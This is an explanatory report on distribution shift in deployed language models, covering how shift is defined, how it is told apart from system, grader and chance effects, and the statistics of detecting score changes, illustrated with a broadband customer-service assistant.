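# Distribution shift in deployed language models: how it is defined, detected and separated from ordinary error

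## What counts as distribution shift, and what else can lower a model's score

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model receives at one time and another set of data, such as its training examples or the requests it handled a month earlier. In statistics, a "distribution" describes how often each kind of case occurs. A spam filter trained on mail from 2015 receives a different mix of mail today, so it may let more spam through even though nobody has changed the filter.

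Suppose a broadband company uses a language model to answer its customers, and someone grades 200 of the answers each month. In March 180 were acceptable, but in June only 170 were. The questions customers ask may have changed. The company may also have changed its cancellation terms, so that answers that used to be right are now wrong. The model's supplier may have changed a setting, the grader may have become stricter, or the June sample may have been worse by chance. Each of these causes calls for a different fix. If the grader has become stricter, for example, retraining the model on newer prompts would be a needless expense.

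Methods for monitoring a model after release are still unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sorts monitoring into categories and lists the gaps, barriers and open questions. Some of the confusion is about terminology, so the definitions come first.

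### Inputs, right answers and three kinds of shift

Write X for an input and Y for an acceptable response to it. Over a given period, say all the requests that reached the broadband assistant in March, inputs and acceptable responses come in pairs. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair when one picks a request from that period at random. It splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

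The factor p(x) is the mix of inputs, such as how many questions concern billing, how many are in Spanish, and how long they are. The factor p(y | x) is the rule that links an input to its correct response. Distribution shift means that p(x, y) differs between the two periods being compared, so at least one of the factors must have changed. This definition depends only on the data, so a good model may handle a large shift with no drop in its score.

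In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime pictures and then has to work at night. The pictures are darker, but a car should still be labeled as a car. The broadband company has a covariate shift when it sells a new router and router questions go from 10% of traffic to 40%, while the right answer to each question stays the same.

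In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different right response. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a model trained before 2023, which may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. Similarly, a new refund policy can change the right answers to questions about refunds.

The concept of label shift is mostly useful when a model sorts inputs into a few categories. In label shift, the share of each category, p(y), changes, while the inputs within a category, p(x | y), look the same as before. Suppose the broadband company has its model mark messages as urgent or not. In a normal week, 50 messages in 1,000 are urgent. The words "no connection" appear in 20 of those 50 and in 95 of the other 950, so a message with those words is urgent 20 times in 115, or about 17%. In a week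 with an outage, 200 messages in 1,000 are urgent. If the words are as common within each category as before, they appear in 80 of the 200 urgent messages and 80 of the other 800. A message with those words now has a 50% chance of being urgent, so the model's prediction for it should change. Open-ended text has no short list of labels to count, so covariate and concept shift are more useful for describing changes in what chatbots and writing assistants face.

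Terminology varies between authors. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems on unfamiliar data, uses "label shift" for a change in p(y | x), which others call concept shift, and "full shift" for a change in both p(x) and p(y | x). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, uses the term "semantic shift", which includes the appearance of categories the model never learned, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. When two papers seem to disagree about label shift, it helps to compare their formulas first.

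The kind of shift also depends on what the input X includes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. If the input also names the product, these become two different inputs, each with one right label. Similarly, if the operator's software puts today's date at the top of every prompt, the Messi question of 2022 and the Messi question of 2024 are different inputs, and what was a concept shift becomes a covariate shift. This change in classification doesn't help a model that has no information about the transfer. Anyone who reports either kind of shift should therefore say what the input contains, including dates and attached documents.

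Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns against naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to stay fixed has done so. This matters most for covariate shift, because many standard corrections assume a stable p(y | x). For example, a new router may bring new questions and also change the right answer to some old ones, such as "which light should be green?"

### Many acceptable responses, and somebody who grades them

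The formulas above come from problems with one right label per input, but a prompt such as "Write a polite reply to this complaint" has thousands of acceptable answers. For such prompts, we can replace the single label with the set A(x) of all acceptable responses to input x. Concept shift then means that A(x) has gained or lost responses for some inputs.

This definition is a little stricter than a literal change in p(y | x). If customer-service staff start signing off with "kind regards" instead of "best wishes", the distribution of good replies changes, but no reply becomes wrong. A change in A(x) also need not make a particular system less accurate. Once the company stops sending paper invoices, answers that offer them drop out of A(x), but an assistant that never offered them is as accurate as before.

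Nobody can list A(x). What an operator has is a grader: a person, a program or another language model that looks at an input x and a response r and returns g(x, r) = 1 for acceptable or 0 for unacceptable. The measured error rate over n graded responses is the average

(1/n) · Σ (1 − g(xᵢ, rᵢ))

Tamang and colleagues call such an average the empirical risk and distinguish it from the true risk, the expected loss over the whole population, which nobody observes. In June's sample, 170 of 200 answers were acceptable, so the empirical error rate was 15%. The true rate for all of June's answers could be 12% or 18%.

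The average score depends on the inputs, the system's replies and how the grader judges them. The grader's judgments can also stop matching A(x). For example, if the refund policy changes but the answer key doesn't, the grader will fail correct answers about the new policy. Even if the policy stays the same, a new version of the judging model might mark down long answers.

Zhao treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution. In that account, a benchmark for language models fixes a distribution over prompts, formats and scores together, so a change of grader is a distribution shift. This is reasonable because developers tune their models to whatever does the scoring, and a different grader changes what they tune for. For diagnosis, it is more convenient to keep scoring separate because it can be tested separately. An operator who suspects the grader can have the old and new graders mark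 the same stored responses without running the model. From here on, "distribution shift" covers only changes in inputs and right answers.

### Shifted compared with what?

Data is shifted only relative to other data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* classified 619 experiments from 449 papers under five headings, one of which covers the datasets each shift lies between: the initial training data, later training data, or test data. Someone who runs a deployed model can also use the model's past traffic for comparison.

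Researchers have traditionally called an input "out-of-distribution" when it is unlike the training data. For a language model, the natural reference would be the pretraining corpus, the text from which it first learns to predict the next word. This definition is hard to apply to models trained on much of the web, and Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *LUNA*. Outsiders often cannot get the training data, and when they can, there is too much of it to search. A model that does thousands of tasks also has no single task whose boundary could be drawn. A common workaround is to test on text published after the training data end, but the test becomes outdated when the next model has a later cutoff. Song and colleagues used changes of style, such as turning contemporary English into something like Shakespeare, which is a slightly odd choice of unfamiliar material because the models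 were presumably trained on Shakespeare.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch so that its training data would be known. The data came from TinyStories, a collection of stories generated by GPT-4 and essentially free of typing errors, which the model processed letter by letter. The experimenters then misspelled a chosen percentage of the words, with one error per word. Typing errors are almost certainly new to this model, but they are certainly not new to a commercial model trained on years of internet forum posts, and hardly anyone outside the company could say what would be. A clean definition of shift is therefore available mainly for models that nobody deploys. For other models, the shift is often what *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls an "assumed shift", meaning that a study takes a difference between training and test data for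 granted. Its example is BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, some of which aim to measure generalisation in models whose training data are not public. Zhao notes that the opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can look robust when the benchmark happens to resemble its pretraining data.

The pretraining corpus is a poor baseline for monitoring, but it helps explain particular gaps in a model's knowledge. For example, the training data's cutoff date is often public, and it is enough to explain why a model doesn't know about Messi's move.

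Fine-tuning prompts are a much smaller set of example requests, used with model responses to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) define shift as a measurable change in users' prompts after deployment relative to the fine-tuning prompts. They had those prompts because they did the fine-tuning themselves. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024, trained smaller models on one part and tested them on another. Fine-tuning prompts are the right reference for a company that fine-tunes its own model and wants to know whether to collect new examples. A company that rents a model from a supplier usually doesn't have the fine-tuning prompts to compare with.

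The evaluation set is the collection of test prompts used to score the model before release. Comparing traffic with it helps show whether the published score reflects what customers will get. A gap between the two doesn't necessarily mean that anything has changed, because the evaluation set may never have matched real use. Tamang and colleagues illustrate sample selection bias with a handwriting dataset whose collectors discard illegible characters, even though real handwriting contains them. People who write test prompts for chatbots similarly tend to leave out the half-sentences and wrong attachments that real users have sent since the first day.

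When a score falls, most operators need to compare current traffic with an earlier window of production traffic, because they want to know what has changed since the system did well. The earlier window has the same kinds of users, the same logging and, with some care, the same grader. However, the earlier period may not have been good or typical. December traffic differs from November traffic every year, and if a system has always been bad at Spanish, the comparison will show no shift.

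Suppose the broadband company fine-tuned its model on English prompts and tested it on 500 English questions, and that 30% of its traffic has been in Spanish since launch. There is a large shift in language between the fine-tuning prompts and the traffic, and between the evaluation set and the traffic, but none between March and June. Spanish questions may well account for many of the errors in both months, but they cannot by themselves explain why the model did worse in June than in March.

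Below, "shift" means a difference between an earlier reference window of production traffic and a current window, unless another reference is specified. A shift is harmful if it raises the error rate by more than a tolerance the operator set in advance.

### Where the inputs change

Distribution shift is most visible in prompts, whose topics, language, length and form can all change. For example, a consumer website might publish a 400-word template for complaints to internet providers, with headings and legal phrases, and a week later a fifth of complaints might follow it. Those customers want the same things as before, but their prompts are ten times as long, with the actual fault described in the middle.

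Changes in documents can affect any system that looks things up or lets users attach files. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, report that reading-comprehension models trained on Wikipedia did poorly on *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Those models were much smaller than today's, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over, but the categories do. A company can add documents of a new kind, such as engineers' notes beside the customer handbook. It can also reformat old ones. For example, exporting a price list as a two-column PDF may put each price next to the wrong product in the text the model receives. Documents can also become outdated without changing. If a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 in May and the refund page still lists 30 in June, a check on the documents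 alone would find nothing, because only the correct answer has changed.

A change in who uses a model can shift the distribution of prompts, even if each person writes as before. Seegmiller and Preum grouped the users behind the WildChat prompts, using IP addresses as a proxy for people, by when they first appeared (early, medium or late) and how many queries they sent per day (low, medium or high). Eight of the nine groups had enough data. They also compared nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo, and kept only English prompts so that differences between places would not be differences of language. Prompts differed measurably between groups, between places and over time. A single heavy user can also shift the distribution, because it is made up of requests rather than people. If an assistant gets 1,000 requests a day and one new customer, a reseller, connects a script that sends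 another 1,000, half the traffic now comes from a single account.

Workflows are chains of steps in which the model calls tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and uses the results in its next step. A team that used its coding assistant to fix one function at a time may start asking it to migrate a whole codebase. Each instruction still looks ordinary on its own, but a job now takes 60 tool calls instead of five, and by the end most of what the model reads is tool output and its own earlier work. New tools also bring new kinds of text, and an outside service can change its replies overnight, for instance by switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Zhao's list of shifts for language models includes new tools and programming interfaces, along with new laws, dialects and very long contexts.

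### Inputs and system

A language model receives its input as one string of text, which includes the operator's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's question, retrieved documents and tool results. An edit to the system prompt therefore changes the model's input just as a new question does. For the operator, though, the two changes are different, because the operator wrote the edit, has a record of its date and can quickly undo it.

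This report distinguishes changed inputs from a changed system. Inputs are the user prompts, documents and tool reports about the world that reach the system from outside. The system is everything the provider or the operator controls, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt, the retrieval settings, the tools' code, the reasoning effort (how long the model works before it answers) and the serving software. Editing the system prompt therefore changes the system, and so does a supplier's silent update to a rented model, even though the company renting it had no say. Some cases are hard to tell apart from the model's output. A weather service switching to Fahrenheit is a changed input, while a conversion error in the operator's own code for calling the service is a changed system, but the model receives the same wrong number in both cases.

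Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, show why it is useful to distinguish distribution shift from other causes of decline. In March and April 2026, users complained that the assistant had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. On March 26, it released a change meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning from a session a single time, after an hour of inactivity, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, the company added an instruction to the system prompt to keep messages short, and one evaluation in a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop.

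All three are changes to the system, and customers who used the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic reports that at first the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problem. Someone who saw only the complaints could have blamed a change in users' prompts and had no way to check.

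### Five explanations for a fallen score

The broadband company's fall from 180 to 170 acceptable answers can now have five explanations, which may also act together.

| Explanation | What differs between March and June | How it could lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Only which requests landed in the sample, and the random element in the model's replies | June's 200 happen to include more of the cases the system always gets wrong |
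| Changed inputs | The mix of requests, p(x) | The new router brings more technical questions, which the system has always handled less well |
| Changed right answers | The set of acceptable responses, A(x) | The refund period is now 14 days and the assistant still says 30 |
| Changed system | Weights, system prompt, retrieval, tools, effort or serving software | The supplier lowers the default reasoning effort |
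| Changed scoring | The grader, g(x, r) | A new judging model fails answers that contain no link |

Textbook accounts of distribution shift mostly concern the second and third rows. Zhao, for instance, writes the risk of a predictor f on the deployment distribution Q as its risk on the training distribution P plus a price for the change:

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f)

Here Δ(f) is the increase in loss from P to Q, with the same f in both cases. In a commercial service, f may change several times a month, with or without an announcement. The loss function can also change if the judge is a language model.

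One event often sets off several of the five. When the company raises its prices, more customers write about prices, the right answers to their questions change, somebody edits the system prompt to explain the increase, and somebody else adds a line about it to the grading instructions. Effects can also cancel out. A worse system with easier questions may score 180 again, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that nothing changed. Zhao points out that a model's outputs also influence its users, who then adapt their prompts. If the assistant gets worse, customers will rephrase and ask again, and the logs will show a real change in the inputs that is a result of the decline, not its cause.

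### Ordinary error, competence and the single wrong answer

Ordinary error means the mistakes a deployed model makes at its usual rate on its usual inputs, including chance variation in that rate from one sample to the next. If the broadband assistant is usually wrong one time in ten, then 20 wrong answers in a monthly sample of 200 are ordinary error, and so are the 17 or 24 that chance produces in some months.

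Competence is how well a system does on a specified, fixed set of inputs. A score on live traffic also depends on what customers ask. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of billing questions and 75% of technical ones correctly. If 100 questions include 80 about billing and 20 technical ones, it gets 76 + 15 = 91 right. If they include 50 of each, it gets 47.5 + 37.5 = 85 right. The score falls by six points, although the assistant is as competent as before on each kind of question.

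In June, a customer asked about the new router and the assistant gave false instructions. We cannot tell from this answer alone whether the error reflects distribution shift, because the assistant occasionally gave false instructions about the old router too. Shift is a difference between two populations of requests, and one request is not enough to show what the rest of its population looks like.

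A single wrong answer is weak evidence of a harmful shift. Suppose the usual error rate is 10%, the rate after such a shift is 20%, and the operator initially gives the shift a 20% chance of having happened. If a randomly chosen answer is wrong, the odds of a shift double from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, which raises its probability to 33%, because a wrong answer is twice as likely after the shift as without it. The same answer would also double the odds of a changed system or a changed grader if that change would have doubled the measured error rate. This calculation assumes that the answer was picked at random, but wrong answers usually come to light through customer complaints. Someone looking for a wrong answer in the complaints folder would be sure to find one with or without a shift, so finding one doesn't change the odds.

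A single unusual input, like a single wrong answer, is weak evidence of distribution shift. Detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, as Song and colleagues describe them, estimate how probable an input is under the reference distribution and flag it if that probability is below a threshold. If the threshold is set to flag 1% of reference inputs, a month with 10,000 requests will produce about 100 flags even when nothing has shifted. Any of the flagged requests may look very strange, but a count well above 100, such as 500, would suggest a shift.

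A single wrong answer comes closest to showing a shift when the right answer has changed. Suppose the assistant says "30 days" in June, after a dated company memo changed the refund period to 14 days. The memo shows that the right response to that question has changed, but not why the assistant got it wrong. The assistant may have read the old refund page, or it may have read the new one and made the same kind of mistake it made in March.

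## Measure how much scores vary when nothing has changed

The broadband assistant's score fell from 90% in March to 85% in June. Before looking for a cause, the company should measure how much the score varies when the mix of inputs, the right answers, the system and the grader all stay the same. The score can still change because one month's sample may contain harder requests than another's. In addition, the model's wording is partly random, the serving software can introduce small differences, and a grader may pass a response once and fail it another time.

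### The standard error of a score

The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the value an unlimited sample would give. For a proportion p of acceptable answers to n independent prompts, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 450 of 500 answers are acceptable, p is 0.9 and the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p, from 87.4% to 92.6%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every evaluation score.

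The standard error of the difference between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, √(1.34² + 1.34²) ≈ 1.9 points. Two samples of 500 from the same unchanged system will differ by 3 points or more about one time in nine, so a 3-point fall is weak evidence that anything has changed.

The broadband company grades only 200 answers a month. Its standard errors are 2.1 points for March and 2.5 for June, so the standard error of the difference is 3.3 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 11.5 points to a rise of 1.5. Chance could explain the whole decline, but the numbers are also compatible with a serious fault.

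### Hard prompts and random answers

Two assistants can both score 90% for different reasons. One always succeeds on 90% of prompts and always fails on the rest. The other has a 90% chance of success on every prompt. With 500 fresh prompts, both scores have a standard error of 1.3 points. But if the company reruns the same 500 prompts, the first assistant gets the same score each time, while the second one's score varies as much as before.

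Real systems fall somewhere between the two. Miller splits the variance of a graded answer s into two parts:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²]

Here x is the chance of success on a particular prompt, and σ² is the variance of repeated answers to that prompt. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Some developers rerun one set of questions and report the spread as their margin of error, which leaves out the data noise.

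Averaging the grades of K answers to each prompt divides the prediction noise by K. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Two answers per prompt cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding prompts reduces both parts of the variance, so it is usually a better use of a grading budget.

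Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores vary less, unless the model is also used at temperature zero. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word, and at zero it always picks the likeliest one. A test run at a lower temperature therefore measures a different system from the one customers use. For example, if a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions ranges evenly from one third to 1, its expected score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero, because it now always gives the answer it used to favour.

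### Different outputs at temperature zero

Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

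The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they sometimes change which word is most likely, and the rest of the answer can then differ too. The same prompt may therefore get a different answer because more people are using the service.

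The engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of their fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for another serving program, SGLang.

Answers worded differently often get the same grade, so the effect on scores may be small, but it isn't always. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine points.

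### Comparing the same prompts in pairs

Suppose the company sends the same 500 prompts to an old and a new version of its assistant. The old version gets 450 right and the new one 435, a fall of 3 points. On 25 prompts a right answer became wrong, on 10 a wrong answer became right, and on the other 465 the grade stayed the same. If we score these changes as −1, +1 and 0, the standard error of their average is

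√((35/500 − 0.03²)/500) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 points. The fall is now about 2.6 standard errors from zero, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. If we treated the same scores as two independent samples, the fall would be only 1.5 standard errors.

Pairing helps because most prompts are easy for both versions or hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the versions are compared prompt by prompt. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test. If the models' scores are treated as two separate samples, they must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

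The company cannot pair scores from March's live traffic with scores from June's, because customers asked different questions. It can pair scores when it runs the same stored prompts through two systems or gives the same stored responses to two graders.

### Related prompts

The formula for the standard error assumes that scores on different prompts are independent. If one customer sends five messages about the same fault, the assistant may well get all five right or all five wrong. When prompts come in groups of m and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose 100 customers send five prompts each. If the scores within a group are uncorrelated, the standard error is still 1.3 points. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 2.3, and with a correlation of 1 it is 3.0, the same as for 100 prompts.

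Miller's formula for these "clustered" standard errors also covers groups of unequal size. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the simple one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote 30 questions about a model's self-interest and phrased each in six ways. Kaplan treats the resulting 180 prompts as 30 independent units and resamples whole questions to estimate the error. In live traffic, a group might be a customer account, a long conversation, or all the messages about one outage.

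### The smallest detectable change

Before collecting data, an operator can work out how large a change the test is likely to detect. The usual standard allows false alarms 5% of the time and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The smallest detectable change is then

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE of the difference = 2.8 × SE of the difference

With two independent samples of 500 and a starting score of 90%, the true score has to fall to about 84% to meet this standard, or to about 80% with samples of 200. The broadband company's monthly check would therefore miss a doubling of the error rate, from 10% to 20%, about one time in five. To detect a 3-point fall reliably, it would need about 1,800 graded answers from each month.

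When two systems answer the same questions, collecting several answers per question can make smaller differences between them detectable. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each system instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Testing a system against itself

An A/A test compares a system with itself, so any difference it finds is noise. Kaplan calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice before trusting a scale. An A/A test can reveal sources of variation that the formulas leave out.

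*LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model, answered the same 150 school maths problems ten times in one day at temperature 0.7. Its scores varied by 4.7 points, from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 10 (22%) differed by 3 points or more, so treating any 3-point gap as a decline would often have raised a false alarm. A paired test flagged none of the 45. At temperature zero, the model's answer changed on only one problem over five runs.

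The ten scores have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. By the formula above, the score on a fresh sample of 150 problems would have a larger standard error, about 3.0 points, because the problems would differ too. An A/A test on fixed prompts therefore gives too small a margin for scores on live traffic. The company can instead split one month's customers at random into two halves, compare the halves' scores, and repeat this many times. Splitting by customer keeps related requests together.

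Arnob also estimates that running the 150 problems once could reliably detect a change of 8.15 points, and running them five times could detect a change of 3.6. The detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, which assumes that randomness in the model's answers is the only noise. That assumption is reasonable for someone who cares only about those 150 problems. But a real update usually helps on some problems and hurts on others, so its average effect on new problems is more uncertain than these figures suggest.

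Frequent checking also causes false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a team that watches for changes in a grader and runs a standard 5% test after every new observation. The test raised at least one false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed, because each repetition was another chance for a false alarm. A company can avoid this by fixing a few test dates in advance. Li instead uses a method designed for constant checking. It tracks a gambler's bankroll through a series of imaginary bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The odds are fair if that hypothesis is true, so in that case the chance that the bankroll ever grows tenfold is at most 10%, however often anyone checks.

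### Regrading old responses

A biased grader can still detect change if its bias stays the same. Kaplan argues that a grader's errors cancel when it marks responses from before and after a change, unless the change affects only things the grader misses. For pass-or-fail grades, the errors cancel only partly. Suppose a grader passes 95% of acceptable answers and 20% of unacceptable ones. If the true score falls from 90% to 85%, the measured score falls from 87.5% to 83.75%, a drop of 3.75 points instead of 5. A few human labels can correct the estimate, as the section on harm explains.

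Changing the grader can affect a score more than changing anything else in the test. Messing had three models judge 141 responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges, including how they scored particular responses and how their scores changed with the wording of the instructions, made up 73% of the variance in the average score. Standard errors that ignored these sources of variance were 53–70% too small in this test and in another on political ideology. Grading more responses does not remove this uncertainty. If three reasonable graders would score a system at 86%, 90% and 94%, those gaps will remain however many responses they grade.

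To find out whether the grader has changed, an operator can regrade stored responses:

1. Save a random sample of a few hundred responses from the reference window, along with the prompts, the grades, the grading instructions and everything else the grader received.
2. Have the current grader mark them without seeing the old grades.
3. Have it mark them a second time, to measure how often it disagrees with itself.
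4. Compare the old and new grades response by response, using the paired standard error.

Suppose the broadband company does this with its 200 responses from March, of which 180 originally passed. June's grader fails 12 of those and passes three that had failed, so 171 pass. The pass rate falls by 4.5 points, with a standard error of 1.9 points. These responses were written in March, so neither June's customers nor June's model can have affected them. When June's grader grades both months, March scores 85.5% and June 85%, so the 5-point decline shrinks to half a point.

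When a right answer has changed, the grader should judge each response by the answer that was correct when the assistant gave it. If the refund period went from 30 days to 14 in May, for example, the grader should use the 30-day policy for March's responses. Otherwise it will fail answers that were correct at the time.

### How much graders change between versions

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. Scores shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100. One model became unavailable partway through the study, which is a good reason to store grades while the old grader still works. Averaging repeated grades from the same model made the scores more stable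 but not more accurate.

Detecting subtler changes takes more stored responses. Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, which raised most scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 human-labelled responses, and one regraded for every 20 new items, the monitor detected the replacement in 7% of runs. With 200 responses, and one regraded for every five new items, it detected the replacement in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second.

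Replacing a grader with a newer version can raise or lower scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment could convert old scores into new ones. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though its written comments still fitted each proposal.

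Zhang and Yang therefore recommend checking more than the average score. If a new grader gives over half the responses the same score, operators shouldn't use it. If its ranking of the responses differs from the old grader's by more than its own rankings differ between two passes, they should regrade the old responses or keep the old grader. They can adjust the old scores only if the new grader scores higher or lower overall but ranks the responses the same way. The stored responses should also come from the kind of work being graded, since the Mistral model that failed on proposals could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones.

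### When the grader stays the same

An unchanged grader can become less accurate because it receives unfamiliar material. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judge models to pick the correct answer from a pair. On difficult maths problems, judges trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. All the judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. The broadband company's grader may lack information about the new router and mark correct answers about it as wrong. Regrading March's responses cannot reveal this, because none of them mention the router. Someone who knows the product has to check a random sample of June's grades.

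Human graders may change their standards as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine experienced developers graded outputs from language models, and several changed their criteria, which the study calls "criteria drift". Two participants began by failing any response that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more responses, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Others wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of mistakes. If the same people grade responses from March and June in random order, with the dates removed, any change in their standards will affect both months about equally.

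Ratings from users are harder to interpret, because only some users leave them. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 customers are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied customers and 10% of the others rate the assistant. The company receives 90 positive and 100 negative ratings, so its approval rate is 47%, although 90% of customers are satisfied. If a forum thread then encourages unhappy customers to complain and their response rate doubles, approval falls to 31% even though the assistant has not changed. Collecting more ratings would shrink the standard error but would not remove this bias. A fall in approval is a good reason to grade a random sample of conversations, including unrated ones.

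## Detect a change in the inputs

The broadband company grades only 200 answers a month because grading takes time. Checking whether customers are asking different things requires no grades, so the company can compare thousands of requests from March with thousands from June. This comparison covers only the inputs, so it cannot detect when only the right answers have changed, for example because of a new refund policy.

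The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference window and a current window of equal length that cover the same days of the week.
2. Draw a sample from each window in the same way.
3. Convert each text into something a program can compare, such as a topic label or a list of numbers.
4. Compute a distance between the two samples.
5. Compute the same distance between random splits of one window, and see whether the distance between the windows is larger.

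A change in how a company samples its data can look like a change in its customers. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about translation averaged 1.35 turns, while those about learning or advice were longer. If the company samples whole conversations in March and single messages in June, advice will seem to have become more popular, because longer conversations contribute more messages. The company should also remove its system prompt from the text, since an edit to the prompt in May would make every June input look new.

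### Metadata, topic labels, words and embeddings

| Representation | Changes it can detect | Changes it can miss | What the company has to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Language, length, region, attachments | New questions of the usual length in the usual language | A few facts about each request |
| Topic labels from a model | Growth or decline of listed topics | Changes within a topic, and topics missing from the list | One or more labels per request |
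| Word overlap | New product names, templates and stock phrases | Familiar words used for a new purpose | The text, or counts of words |
| Embeddings | Changes of meaning, including topics nobody listed | A changed number, date or "not" | Hundreds of numbers per request |

Metadata is the easiest to compare. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), industry monitoring tools mostly use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for measurements such as length and the Population Stability Index for categories. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of March's messages and 25% of June's have at most 20 words, and the gap is smaller at every other length, the statistic is 0.15. The Population Stability Index is Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new shares of category i. If technical questions rise from 10% to 20% of traffic and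 everything else counts as one category, the index is 0.1 × ln 2 − 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08.

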